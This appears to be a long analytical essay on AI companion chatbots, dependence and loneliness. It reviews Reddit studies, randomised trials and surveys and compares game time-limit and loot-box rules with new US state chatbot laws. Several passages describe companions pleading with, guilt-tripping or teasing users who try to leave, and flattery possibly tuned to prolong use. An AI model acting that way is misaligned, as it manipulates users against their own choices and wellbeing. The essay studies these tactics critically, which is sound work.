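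But a companion can be warm without pleading. In the first goodbye experiment, even the plain goodbye was kind. Jessie wished the user "a calm and peaceful day", and most people then left. Flourish is also a supportive companion, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. One app can't prove that a companion business can thrive without such tactics, but it does show that the technology doesn't inevitably produce them.

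A chatbot's warmth becomes pressure when its reply makes the user feel bad about a choice they have already made. Suppose Dana writes that they have accepted a friend's invitation to go out. "Have fun, and tell me about it later" is affectionate and makes it easier to go, so the chatbot acts as a secure base. "You always pick your friends over me" uses the same attachment to keep Dana at home by making it feel unkind to go.

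Wording alone doesn't always reveal whether a chatbot is pressuring a user to stay. "Before you go, one more thing" is helpful if it introduces a reminder that tomorrow's exam starts at nine. A user may want a jealous character in a story, but the same jealousy is pressure once the user steps out of the story to say that it is bedtime. Judging such messages fairly means considering whether the user is really trying to leave and whether the reason to stay serves them.

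Attachment is harder to judge when the chatbot doesn't plead with users to stay. Hiniker and colleagues would allow designers to encourage attachment only for a specific goal that benefits the user, such as making therapy more effective. This principle is sensible, but a company could easily get around it by declaring that companionship is the goal. Measuring whether the companion serves as a secure base would help to prevent this. If users see more of their friends and try more things offline as the months pass, the attachment is probably doing them good, however often they come back.

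## Dependence and harm among chatbot users

Some studies have followed chatbot users for up to a year, and others have collected accounts from people who say they can't stop using chatbots. Both bear on premise 4, that users respond to a chatbot as players do to a game. For the argument from games to work, some users must lose control and suffer as a result, and the chatbot must help to cause this.

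### People who say they are addicted

Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for posts about chatbot addiction, added popular comments, and kept 334 entries in which people described their own addictive use. Of these, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The table shows the six most common symptoms.

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with the chatbot | 109 | 55% |
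| Conflict with other tasks and normal functioning | 63 | 32% |
| Difficulty managing emotions | 47 | 24% |
| Relapse after trying to cut down | 45 | 23% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% |
| Use that changes mood | 28 | 14% |

One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. That fits the ordinary meaning of addiction well. But conflict, the symptom closest to the impairment that a diagnosis requires, appears in only 19 per cent of the 334 entries. The true share is probably higher, because a short post can easily leave out problems such as a failed exam. The nine symptoms the researchers counted do not include tolerance, one of Griffiths's six components of addiction.

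Symptoms also varied with the kind of use. Among entries with symptoms, preoccupation was more common in escapist role-play (66 per cent) than in attachment to a companion (47 per cent). Difficulty managing emotions was about twice as common among companion users (36 per cent) as among role-players (17 per cent). One companion user remembered crying over the time spent on something imaginary, but carried on because it felt good and ended up lonely again.

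In 22 entries, people linked their role-play to maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. One person said that daydreaming had long been a problem but that Character.AI had made it far more intense.

Namvarpour and colleagues collected similar posts from teenagers. About a quarter of the 318 posts described using Character.AI for emotional or psychological support, according to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*. Some teenagers reported lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships. The researchers found all six of Griffiths's components in the posts, and Namvarpour said this suggested "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use".

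However, the two teams define conflict differently. The Drexel team describes it as wanting to keep chatting while feeling bad about excessive use. Shen and colleagues defined it as interference with other tasks and normal functioning. A teenager who finishes all their homework but feels guilty about using the app would meet the first definition but not the second.

### What forum posts can establish

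The posts are good evidence that some people have this problem. Hundreds of strangers have little reason to invent failed attempts to quit, and many of them describe specifically what the habit displaced.

Users' posts about losing control of their chatbot use reveal little about how common the problem is. Suppose a service has a million teenage users. If 0.1 per cent of them lose control and 30 per cent of those write a post about it, researchers will find 300 posts. They will also find 300 if 10 per cent lose control and 0.3 per cent of those write a post, though the problem would be 100 times as common.

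How researchers find posts also affects what the problem looks like. Shen and colleagues searched for posts that used the language of addiction. People who read forums about quitting may learn words such as "relapse" and "withdrawal" from one another, which may partly explain why their posts match the components of addiction.

Companies have better data because their records include users who never post anywhere. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that researchers have limited access to chats because they are usually private. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is instead studying simulated conversations and court documents from cases of alleged harm. Court cases are even less typical than forum posts, but the documents can show how a relationship with a chatbot changed over time.

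### The case against calling it an addiction

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a real condition. According to Shen and colleagues, their critique was that earlier studies offered too little evidence that users suffered negative consequences or impaired functioning. Without such evidence, a study of "addiction" may be measuring only heavy chatbot use.

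Dongwook Yoon, the senior researcher on Shen's team, rejects this kind of doubt. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, he calls AI addiction a growing problem that causes many harms and complains that some researchers deny it is real. The 63 entries that mention conflict answer part of the critique because they describe negative consequences. But nobody examined the people who wrote them, so depression or another condition could explain some of the impairment. The study also did not measure whether the problem is growing.

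Even withdrawal can be an ambiguous symptom. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review, likens Replika users' grief and anger over the loss of erotic role-play to withdrawal, but notes that such reactions may not amount to a diagnosable condition. People also feel grief and anger when a partner leaves, and this isn't taken as evidence of addiction. To distinguish addiction from ordinary grief, a researcher would need to know whether the person had already lost control of their use while the companion was available.

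The sceptics are right that nobody has established chatbot dependence as a distinct disorder. The distress is still real, and a company can have reason to change a product that keeps teenagers awake whether or not psychiatrists recognise a disorder. But distress alone doesn't justify applying gaming research to chatbots, because the conclusions drawn from that research are about loss of control.

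### How a questionnaire can assume its conclusion

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found that some researchers apply the DSM-5's addiction criteria to chatbot use, while others adapt definitions from problematic gaming, internet use or social media. Borrowing these definitions is convenient, but it can lead researchers to assume that problematic chatbot use works like these other problems instead of testing whether it does.

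Suppose a researcher adapts a gaming addiction questionnaire for chatbots, changing "I feel irritable when I can't play" to "I feel irritable when I can't use a chatbot". A student who codes with a chatbot might agree because outages before deadlines frustrate him. He might also report that he uses it more than he did last year, often thinks about what to ask it next, feels relieved when it fixes a bug, and went back to it after trying to code alone. These answers would give him a high addiction score even if he were passing his course and sleeping well. Every question is about a symptom of addiction, so his answers couldn't show that the chatbot was useful to him.

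The usual statistical checks would not reveal the mistake. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the answers to a questionnaire go together. For $k$ questions with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ and similar variances, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.4 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87, which most researchers would consider good. But answers can correlate because people rely on a useful tool or because their use is out of control, and researchers can't tell which from alpha.

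*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence among adolescents* uses a scale adapted from one about emotional dependence on other people. The adapted scale had strong reliability, but the data included no measure of impaired functioning or of how much the adolescents used AI. The researchers acknowledge that this is only preliminary support for the scale.

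The labels and cutoffs used to measure dependence also matter. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76 per cent showed "light to moderate dependence", a category too broad to identify a disorder.

Questionnaires can also miss people who believe they have a problem. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, the 74 young adults who felt dependent on chatbots did not score as dependent on existing scales. When participants described dependence in their own words, they focused on constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, and they worried about losing abilities and confidence. This kind of dependence may be a serious problem for a student, but it has little in common with being unable to stop playing a game.

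### Four weeks of daily chatting

Trials can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to use chatbots in different ways. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial's nine groups combined three ways of chatting (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice).

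The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people with voice chatbots ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text, after adjustment for how long they chatted each day. That adjustment is risky because the type of chatbot affected how long people chatted. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares unusually keen text users with typical users of the engaging voice, which partly undoes the randomisation. A revised abstract reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

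People who chose to chat for longer were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. But because they chose how long to chat, the extra chatting may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week, for example, might both chat more and feel lonelier.

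The trial also gives some evidence against a rapid loss of control. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Emotional dependence started at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people had little of it. However, the average participant was about 40 and 71.5 per cent had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial may have included few of the people most at risk.

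Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it could not test whether using one at all makes people lonelier. Fréget, Reshef and Senik tested this in a trial in France, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They assigned half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The trial included 12,365 adults, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

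The people assigned to chat became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also reported more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often. Yet on average they found the conversations pleasant, so high ratings for individual chats did not mean the chats benefited them. The trial was large, randomised and preregistered, which makes it among the strongest evidence so far that talking to a chatbot about personal matters can cause harm.

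The harm may still be slight. In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, their plan for the analysis, Fréget and colleagues expected about 4,000 people per group to complete the trial. At the usual significance level, the smallest difference that such a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{4000}} \approx 0.06$$

standard deviations, which few people would notice in their own lives.

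A severe effect on a tiny group is also unlikely to explain the results. If only one participant in fifty got worse, each would have to worsen by three standard deviations to move the average by 0.06 standard deviations. Small effects on many people fit the results better, and that pattern differs from gaming disorder.

The trial did not test whether participants lost control over their use, because the researchers had told them to chat every day. It also can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of thinking about personal problems every day. The topic itself may matter, as it seemed to in the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which could leave someone less inclined to call a friend or go out for dinner. A sycophantic chatbot would make that more likely, but a private diary might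 have a similar effect.

### Relief from loneliness

Several experiments have found that chatbots can also comfort lonely people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues compared companion chatbots with other activities. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Users felt less lonely because they felt heard. The review also describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get it.

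UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes another trial, in which first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, talking to a chatbot or keeping a journal. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and appeared to ease negative mood in the moment, but only the students who texted another person were less lonely two weeks later. The comparison may have somewhat favoured the human partners, because the students had briefly met them in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

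The researchers caution that their trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. The trial also included a small test of whether students wanted to continue. Those who had texted another student were the most likely to keep it up after the study, followed by the chatbot users and then those who had kept a journal. Most of the chatbot users evidently did not find it hard to stop.

A person can feel relief after each conversation and still be lonelier after a month. Suppose a chat makes someone feel better for an hour but slightly less likely to phone a friend. Each chat will seem to help, even as the calls they didn't make add up. The immediate relief could reinforce the habit, but that alone would not make it an addiction.

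The benefits may also be greater for people with few alternatives, since someone who rarely leaves home has less time with friends for a chatbot to displace. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The programme had no comparison group, so the decline could have had other causes.

### Companion users over a year

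Many people choose a chatbot for companionship because they already lack company, so surveys of companion users are hard to interpret. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared chat histories. Well-being was higher overall among people who used the chatbot more intensively, but lower among those who used it mainly for companionship.

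The researchers also tested whether intensive use was worse for companion users. If $I$ is the intensity of use in standard deviations, and $C$ is 1 for people who mainly wanted companionship and 0 for everyone else, the relevant part of their model is

$$\text{well-being} = 0.30I - 0.40C - 0.31(I \times C) + \dots$$

Among other users, each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with 0.30 more well-being. Among companion users, the figure was practically zero (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so heavier users had about the same well-being as lighter ones. This difference between the groups disappeared when the researchers instead identified companion users by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

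The result for sharing personal matters is more worrying. The same calculation gives 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so companion users who confided more in the chatbot had lower well-being. Confiding may have made them feel worse, or unhappy people may have had more to confide.

Stanford University (2026) presented the results as showing that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", but a survey conducted at a single time can't show cause and effect. Zhang and colleagues themselves noted that people with lower well-being might be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and they found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship.

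Surveying the same people twice can help show whether heavy chatbot use or low well-being comes first. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Earlier use did not directly predict later well-being after they adjusted for earlier well-being and current use. They found small indirect links, of −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations. People who used the chatbot more intensively at first tended to do so a year later, and more intensive use at that point was associated with lower well-being and less time spent with other people.

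According to the paper's subtitle, companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction", but the last steps of this chain were all measured in the second survey. Someone could have lost touch with friends during the year, become unhappy, and then turned to the chatbot more. The survey would produce the same result, even though the chatbot use would be a consequence of the isolation.

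Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using Character.AI. The odds of still using it were about twice as high for each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start. The researchers did not ask whether people had tried to stop, so this could reflect either a habit that was hard to break or keen users liking the service. The people who didn't answer the second survey may also differ from those who did.

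Even the direction of the link between chatbot use and loneliness depends on how researchers measure loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The researchers, Dunn and Folk, surveyed them four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness when the researchers measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt.

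A single question can detect a bad month that a broader measure can miss, but it is also noisier, so the finding for emotional isolation could be a real short-term effect or measurement error. The French trial makes a real effect more plausible because it found higher loneliness among people assigned to chat.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research on Replika users that combined Reddit posts with interviews. Over two years, some users seemed to feel supported even as their posts showed more signs of distress. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suggests that a companion's constant support makes human relationships seem to take more effort, so people gradually stop reaching out. This is plausible, but people may also start using Replika as their lives are getting worse.

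### Evidence from adolescents

Most of these studies are about adults, although teenagers use companions widely. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12 per cent had used a companion for emotional or mental health support. The teenagers in the Reddit posts may therefore be only a small part of a very large group.

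The most relevant longitudinal evidence comes from China. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study in which adolescents with more anxiety and depression later showed more dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors of AI Dependence* adds that the wish to escape and the wish for social contact each accounted for part of the link between these symptoms and later dependence. An anxious teenager might begin chatting to avoid thinking about school and then come to rely on the chatbot.

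The result resembles Falcione and Weber's for gaming, and the same caution about quick downward spirals applies. The Chinese study also concerned dependence on AI in general, which can include relying on it for homework. It is evidence against a large harmful effect of ordinary AI dependence on the average adolescent, but we can infer much less from it about a 14-year-old who spends every night talking to one chatbot character.

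*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, argues that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a person is already in. A confident user might become more outgoing, while a despairing one might feel worse. Interviews with 30 volunteers can't establish this, but if it is true, even a well-run study could find no average effect when a chatbot had helped some people and harmed others.

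### How far the pattern matches gaming

The clearest similarity between findings on chatbots and games is that people with earlier mental health problems are more likely to report problematic use later. In both fields, evidence that problematic use leads to later mental health problems is mixed. Intensity of use alone is also a poor guide to harm. Fang and colleagues cite gaming research in which intensely involved players had better psychosocial outcomes than lonely players who played more casually. Similarly, heavy Character.AI users had higher well-being overall, but companion users did not.

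It is less clear whether the affected groups are similar in size. Estimates for gaming disorder range from about 2 to 10 per cent of adolescents, depending on the method. Researchers have no comparable range for chatbots because they lack an agreed diagnosis and a questionnaire that reliably distinguishes users like Leo from users like Dana. The affected group may well be small, since most people in the trials used the chatbot little more than they had to, but this is a guess based mainly on adults.

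Gaming researchers have mostly looked for harm among people who have lost control, whereas the French trial found it in people who chatted because researchers asked them to. If chatbots make people lonelier mainly by replacing other company, they could harm someone who has no trouble stopping. A player in a guild at least spends the evening with nine other people, whereas talking to a chatbot character doesn't introduce Dana to anyone.

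Premise 4 is therefore probably true for some users, in the limited sense that they lose control over their chatbot use and suffer as a result. Nobody has shown that this happens through the same mechanisms as in games, and the best causal evidence of harm concerns loneliness rather than addiction. A trial would test the chatbot's role more directly than another survey of how attached users feel. It could help people who already feel dependent cut down for a month and measure their sleep, mood and time with friends.

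## Legal and product limits in games and chatbots

Lawmakers have started to restrict chatbots without waiting for such a trial. Governments had already tried similar limits on games, and the results are the most direct evidence on whether restricting a mechanism reduces the harm (premise 5).

A limit can fail because the idea is wrong or because few companies and players obey it. Suppose that removing loot boxes would prevent 30 per cent of players' gambling problems, but a ban removes them from only a tenth of the games people play. Problems will fall by about

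$$0.10 \times 0.30 = 3\%$$

which a survey could easily miss. Anyone who concluded from that survey that loot boxes were harmless would be blaming the idea for a failure of enforcement.

### Time limits

In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, with none between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021, it cut the allowance to one hour in the evening, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

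In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle, who also led several of the loot box surveys, and a different group of colleagues tested whether the 2019 rule reduced heavy play. They used records of more than seven billion hours of play and counted an account as heavy if someone used it for over four hours a day, at least six days a week. After the rule began, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week, a rise too small to matter by a threshold the researchers had set in advance.

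The study's records did not include players' ages, so it could have missed a drop in heavy play among minors. If minors held a fifth of the heavy accounts and the rule halved heavy play among them, the total would fall by only 10 per cent, and growth among adults could hide that. The study is therefore good evidence that the rule did not greatly reduce heavy gaming overall, but weaker evidence that it failed with children. A Chinese industry report claimed in 2022 that more than 75 per cent of minors played for under three hours a week. But the industry had an interest in showing success, and company records count children who use an adult's account as adults.

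In November 2011, South Korea instead imposed a curfew, a "shutdown law" that blocked under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi and colleagues analysed national youth surveys from 2011 to 2015 and concluded in 2018 that the law had made no practical difference to how long adolescents spent online. Children could avoid the curfew by logging in with a parent's identity number or playing mobile games, most of which the law did not cover. The government abolished the law from January 2022.

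Poor enforcement partly explains both disappointments, but even a well-enforced daily cap would be flawed because hours are a poor guide to harm. It would limit harmless evening play for Isla, the enthusiast who sleeps well and keeps up with school. A curfew is better targeted because it would stop Marek's matches at four in the morning without affecting most of Isla's play, but it would help Marek only if he then slept instead of watching videos.

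California has nevertheless chosen a daily cap for chatbots. Its new law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for under-18s from 1 July 2027:

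- A single continuous session can last no more than one hour.
- Total chatting time can be no more than two hours a day.
- Push notifications are off.
- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next, with some exceptions from the age of 16.

Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent's account is linked. This is stricter than most parental controls, which protect only children whose parents turn them on.

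The daily limit applies separately to each company, so a teenager with three companion apps could chat for six hours. It also has no curfew, so Dana could use both hours between one and three in the morning. The one-hour cut-off could interrupt a story mid-scene. The ban on notifications seems better targeted, since it removes a cue to return without interrupting a conversation the user has chosen to have.

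### Banning loot boxes

In April 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes broke the country's gambling law. Some large companies complied, including Electronic Arts, which stopped selling the currency for FIFA's player packs there in early 2019.

The legal researcher Leon Xiao later checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still sold random rewards, or loot boxes. An earlier count in the United Kingdom, which had no ban, found them in 77 of the top 100. The counts took place at different times, so the small difference means little, but Xiao's count showed no sign that the ban had made loot boxes rare. He also found that players could easily get around the measures taken by companies that did comply.

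Belgium's loot box ban failed mainly because it was poorly enforced. Loot boxes remained available, so the ban doesn't show whether removing them from a country would reduce gambling problems. Better evidence comes from Heroes of the Storm, where problem gamblers' spending fell compared with other players' after loot boxes were removed, but it covers only one game and only spending.

Loot boxes are easy to recognise because an inspector can buy one and see whether its contents are random. A ban on unpredictable rewards in conversation would be much harder to enforce, since an inspector would first have to decide which replies were rewards.

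### How the clause on unpredictable rewards changed

California first attempted such a limit in SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. The July 2025 version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". These phrases describe variable-interval and variable-ratio reinforcement schedules almost exactly. The clause also covered encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" and applied to adults as well as children.

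*SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives unsolicited messages such as "I miss you" as an example of what the clause would prevent. Such a message is more a cue to come back than a variable reward. A plain ban on unprompted emotional messages would have been easier to apply and would not have required proof that chatbots resemble slot machines.

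The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the clause restricted speech. It argued that courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. In a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), the EFF said chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify such a limit on all users, especially adults. Its point about the evidence was reasonable, since no published experiment has isolated the effect of unpredictable replies.

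Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill in September 2025. The EFF's objection may have been one reason, but legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and added exemptions, so they were narrowing the bill as a whole.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from delivering, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise, a system of rewards or affirmations" intended to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a user spends with the companion. The requirement applies only when the company knows, or has reason to believe, that the user is a minor.

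Because Oregon's clause includes the words "or otherwise," it applies equally to random rewards and to a reward that arrives every day at noon. Whether a reward counts depends on its purpose. The clause mentions the slot machine theory but does not depend on it, which is sensible because the theory is untested in chatbots.

Washington's law does not cover reward schedules. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent the use of eight "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. They include prompting a user to return for emotional support and giving excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026).

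California returned to the subject with SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for a ban on variable or unpredictable rewards. The final law does not contain that ban, but it requires companies to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". SB 300, which would have amended the same part of the law, passed the Senate 38–0 in January 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB300* shows it waiting in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in early July.

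### Hard cases for the Oregon clause

The table uses three everyday examples to test where the Oregon clause would apply, and adds a plea for the user to stay as a comparison. It is based on a plain reading of each law, and a court might read them differently.

| Case | Oregon | Washington | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor praises correct answers | Allowed if the software is solely for education | Allowed unless the praise is excessive and designed to build attachment or prolong use | Allowed if the praise suits the context |
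| An app rewards seven daily visits in a row | Probably barred | Barred if it prolongs an emotional relationship | Not named |
| A model gives uneven praise that nobody asked for | Depends on the company's purpose | Depends on whether the praise is excessive and what it was designed to do | Barred if disproportionate, whatever the purpose |
| A companion pleads with a user who is leaving | Barred | Barred | Barred if it discourages a break or claims to have feelings |

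The clause does not cover a maths tutor that writes "Well done" after each correct answer, because the law's definition of a companion excludes software used solely for education. The definition also requires a system to remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustain a personal dialogue. Without this definition, the clause would seem to cover the tutor, since its praise is meant to reinforce the behaviour of practising maths.

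The exclusion would not help if Dana's companion also explained algebra. Its "Well done" would be no more manipulative than the tutor's, but a literal reading of the law could forbid it. The law bars rewards meant to reinforce behaviour *or* to maximise time. A court might read the two purposes together and conclude that only rewards for using the companion are barred. The wording "reinforcing use of the companion" would have been clearer.

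A companion app that rewards someone for a seven-day login streak uses rewards to reinforce a behaviour. Because the reward is predictable, California's 2025 wording on unpredictable rewards probably would not have covered it, though the wording on encouraging engagement might have. Oregon's "or otherwise" covers it. A company could still argue that the app delivers the reward and the companion does not, because the law defines the companion and its platform separately. That would be a strange loophole, since a child sees one product.

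**The uneven compliment.** The chatbot in the career-advice trial by Nepal and colleagues praised people often, despite instructions not to be overly agreeable. If a companion for teenagers did the same, it would be hard to say whose purpose the praise served. The answer may lie in how the company developed it:

- If independent raters chose the better of two answers and happened to like praise, the praise is a by-product, and a purpose of prolonging use would be difficult to prove.
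- If a filter picks whichever reply is most likely to get another message, the company is plainly trying to prolong use, even if nobody there ever mentioned compliments.
- If staff learn from an A/B test that a flattering version keeps people online and release it for that reason, they have adopted that purpose, whatever they intended during training.

Dana's chat log would look the same in all three cases, so a parent could not tell from it whether the company had broken the law. The important evidence would be the company's training records and test results. Under the law, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but many families would struggle to know whether they had a case.

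California's test of proportion avoids this problem because an inspector can apply it to the reply itself. But it would not catch a companion chatbot that gives modest, well-earned compliments just when users tend to leave. No single compliment would be excessive, although the pattern would serve the purpose that Oregon forbids.

### Vagueness and free speech

Companies can reasonably complain that "excessive praise" is unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Washington does not define the term and that it could cover many harmless exchanges. A cautious company might make its chatbot cold to every child, including the anxious adolescents who seem to value warmth most.

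Industry groups made a similar complaint about SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, asking whether a chatbot that ran mock job interviews would "meet a user's social needs". The committee replied that the phrase comes from psychology, where it refers to belonging, friendship and love, and that a mock interview would not normally qualify. This reply settles the interview example but is less helpful for a general assistant that someone consults about both code and a divorce.

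Defenders of the newer clauses can argue that laws often rely on words such as "reasonable", and that companies only have to take reasonable measures, so one excessive compliment would not by itself show that a company had failed. This argument is persuasive for obvious cases, such as a companion that calls a child a genius for saying hello, but it gives little guidance on a chatbot that praises half of all messages. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing sample conversations marked as acceptable or unacceptable, or a test that compares how much a chatbot praises good and bad work.

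An earlier version of SB 1119 defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated the user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and as excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to impair the user's autonomy. The words "or effect" would have removed the need to prove what a company intended. But the definition would have required evidence that flattery prolonged use and undermined choice, probably from experiments that only the company could run. Legislators chose the simpler wording about context, which is less exact but easier to apply.

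Courts have also not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The committee staff who analysed SB 1119 cited a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that the First Amendment may protect an algorithm's output less when no human made the expressive choice. They concluded that the state may stop an AI that is "operating on its own". In a lawsuit over a Florida teenager's death, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the case proceed, but the parties settled before a higher court could rule.

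This argument fits awkwardly with Oregon's purpose test. If a company deliberately wrote its companion's compliments to prolong use, the purpose is easy to prove, but the compliments look more like human speech. Both the free-speech claim and the proof of purpose are weaker if the compliments emerged from training and nobody chose them. Rules on training targets or notifications might avoid some of the difficulty, because they don't require judging individual sentences.

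### Replies to users who want to leave

Oregon's clause on goodbyes has better support than its clause on rewards, because randomised experiments have shown that pleas to stay keep people chatting. Under the goodbye clause, when a user wants to end a conversation, use the companion less or delete an account, the companion must not send unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise try to arouse guilt or sympathy.

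The word "unsolicited" allows for fiction. A teenager who asks for a scene in which a knight begs the hero not to go has solicited the plea. If they then step out of the story to say it is bedtime, a reply that tries to make them feel guilty for leaving would be unsolicited.

However, Oregon's clause seems to miss the most effective tactic in those experiments, hinting at something unsaid, because it arouses curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy. The clause mainly bans cruder tactics, which might drive customers away anyway. Washington and California come closer to covering such hints because both also target statements that discourage minors from taking breaks. A better rule might require the chatbot to accept a clear goodbye and add nothing new unless the user's safety depends on it.

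China's internet regulator took roughly this approach in draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, providers could not make dependence a design goal. They would also have to offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asked to leave, a duty that is easier to check than a ban on arousing sympathy.

### Disclosure and warnings

China has required game companies to publish loot box odds since 2017. Xiao and colleagues examined 100 of the highest-grossing iPhone games there and found that 91 had loot boxes. About 96 per cent of those 91 published their odds, but only 5.5 per cent showed them automatically on the purchase screen, the most prominent method.

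In a separate survey of Chinese players, about 85 per cent of loot box buyers remembered seeing published odds, and 19 per cent of those said that they had spent less as a result. That is

$$0.85 \times 0.19 \approx 16\%$$

of all buyers, if their own reports are accurate. More prominent odds might do better, but most buyers had seen the odds and carried on. This looks more like a limit of the idea than a failure of enforcement. A player may know that a card has a 10 per cent chance of appearing and still want to open one more box.

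The evidence on break messages is firmer for gambling. Auer and Griffiths studied an online slot machine that showed a message after 1,000 consecutive games. With a simple message, 0.67 per cent of these long sessions ended at once. With a fuller message, which addressed common false beliefs and said that few people play so long, 1.39 per cent did. The rate doubled, but the increase amounted to one extra stop in about 140 sessions. These figures leave out any players who may have stopped a little later, and the study did not assign messages to players at random.

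Chatbot laws rely heavily on notices weaker than this. The table combines the laws' enrolled texts with the chart in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

| Law | Who sees repeated notices | What they are told | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | This is AI; take a break | Every 3 hours |
| Oregon | Known or likely minors | This is AI; take a break | Every 3 hours |
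| Washington | Everyone | This is AI | At the start and every 3 hours |
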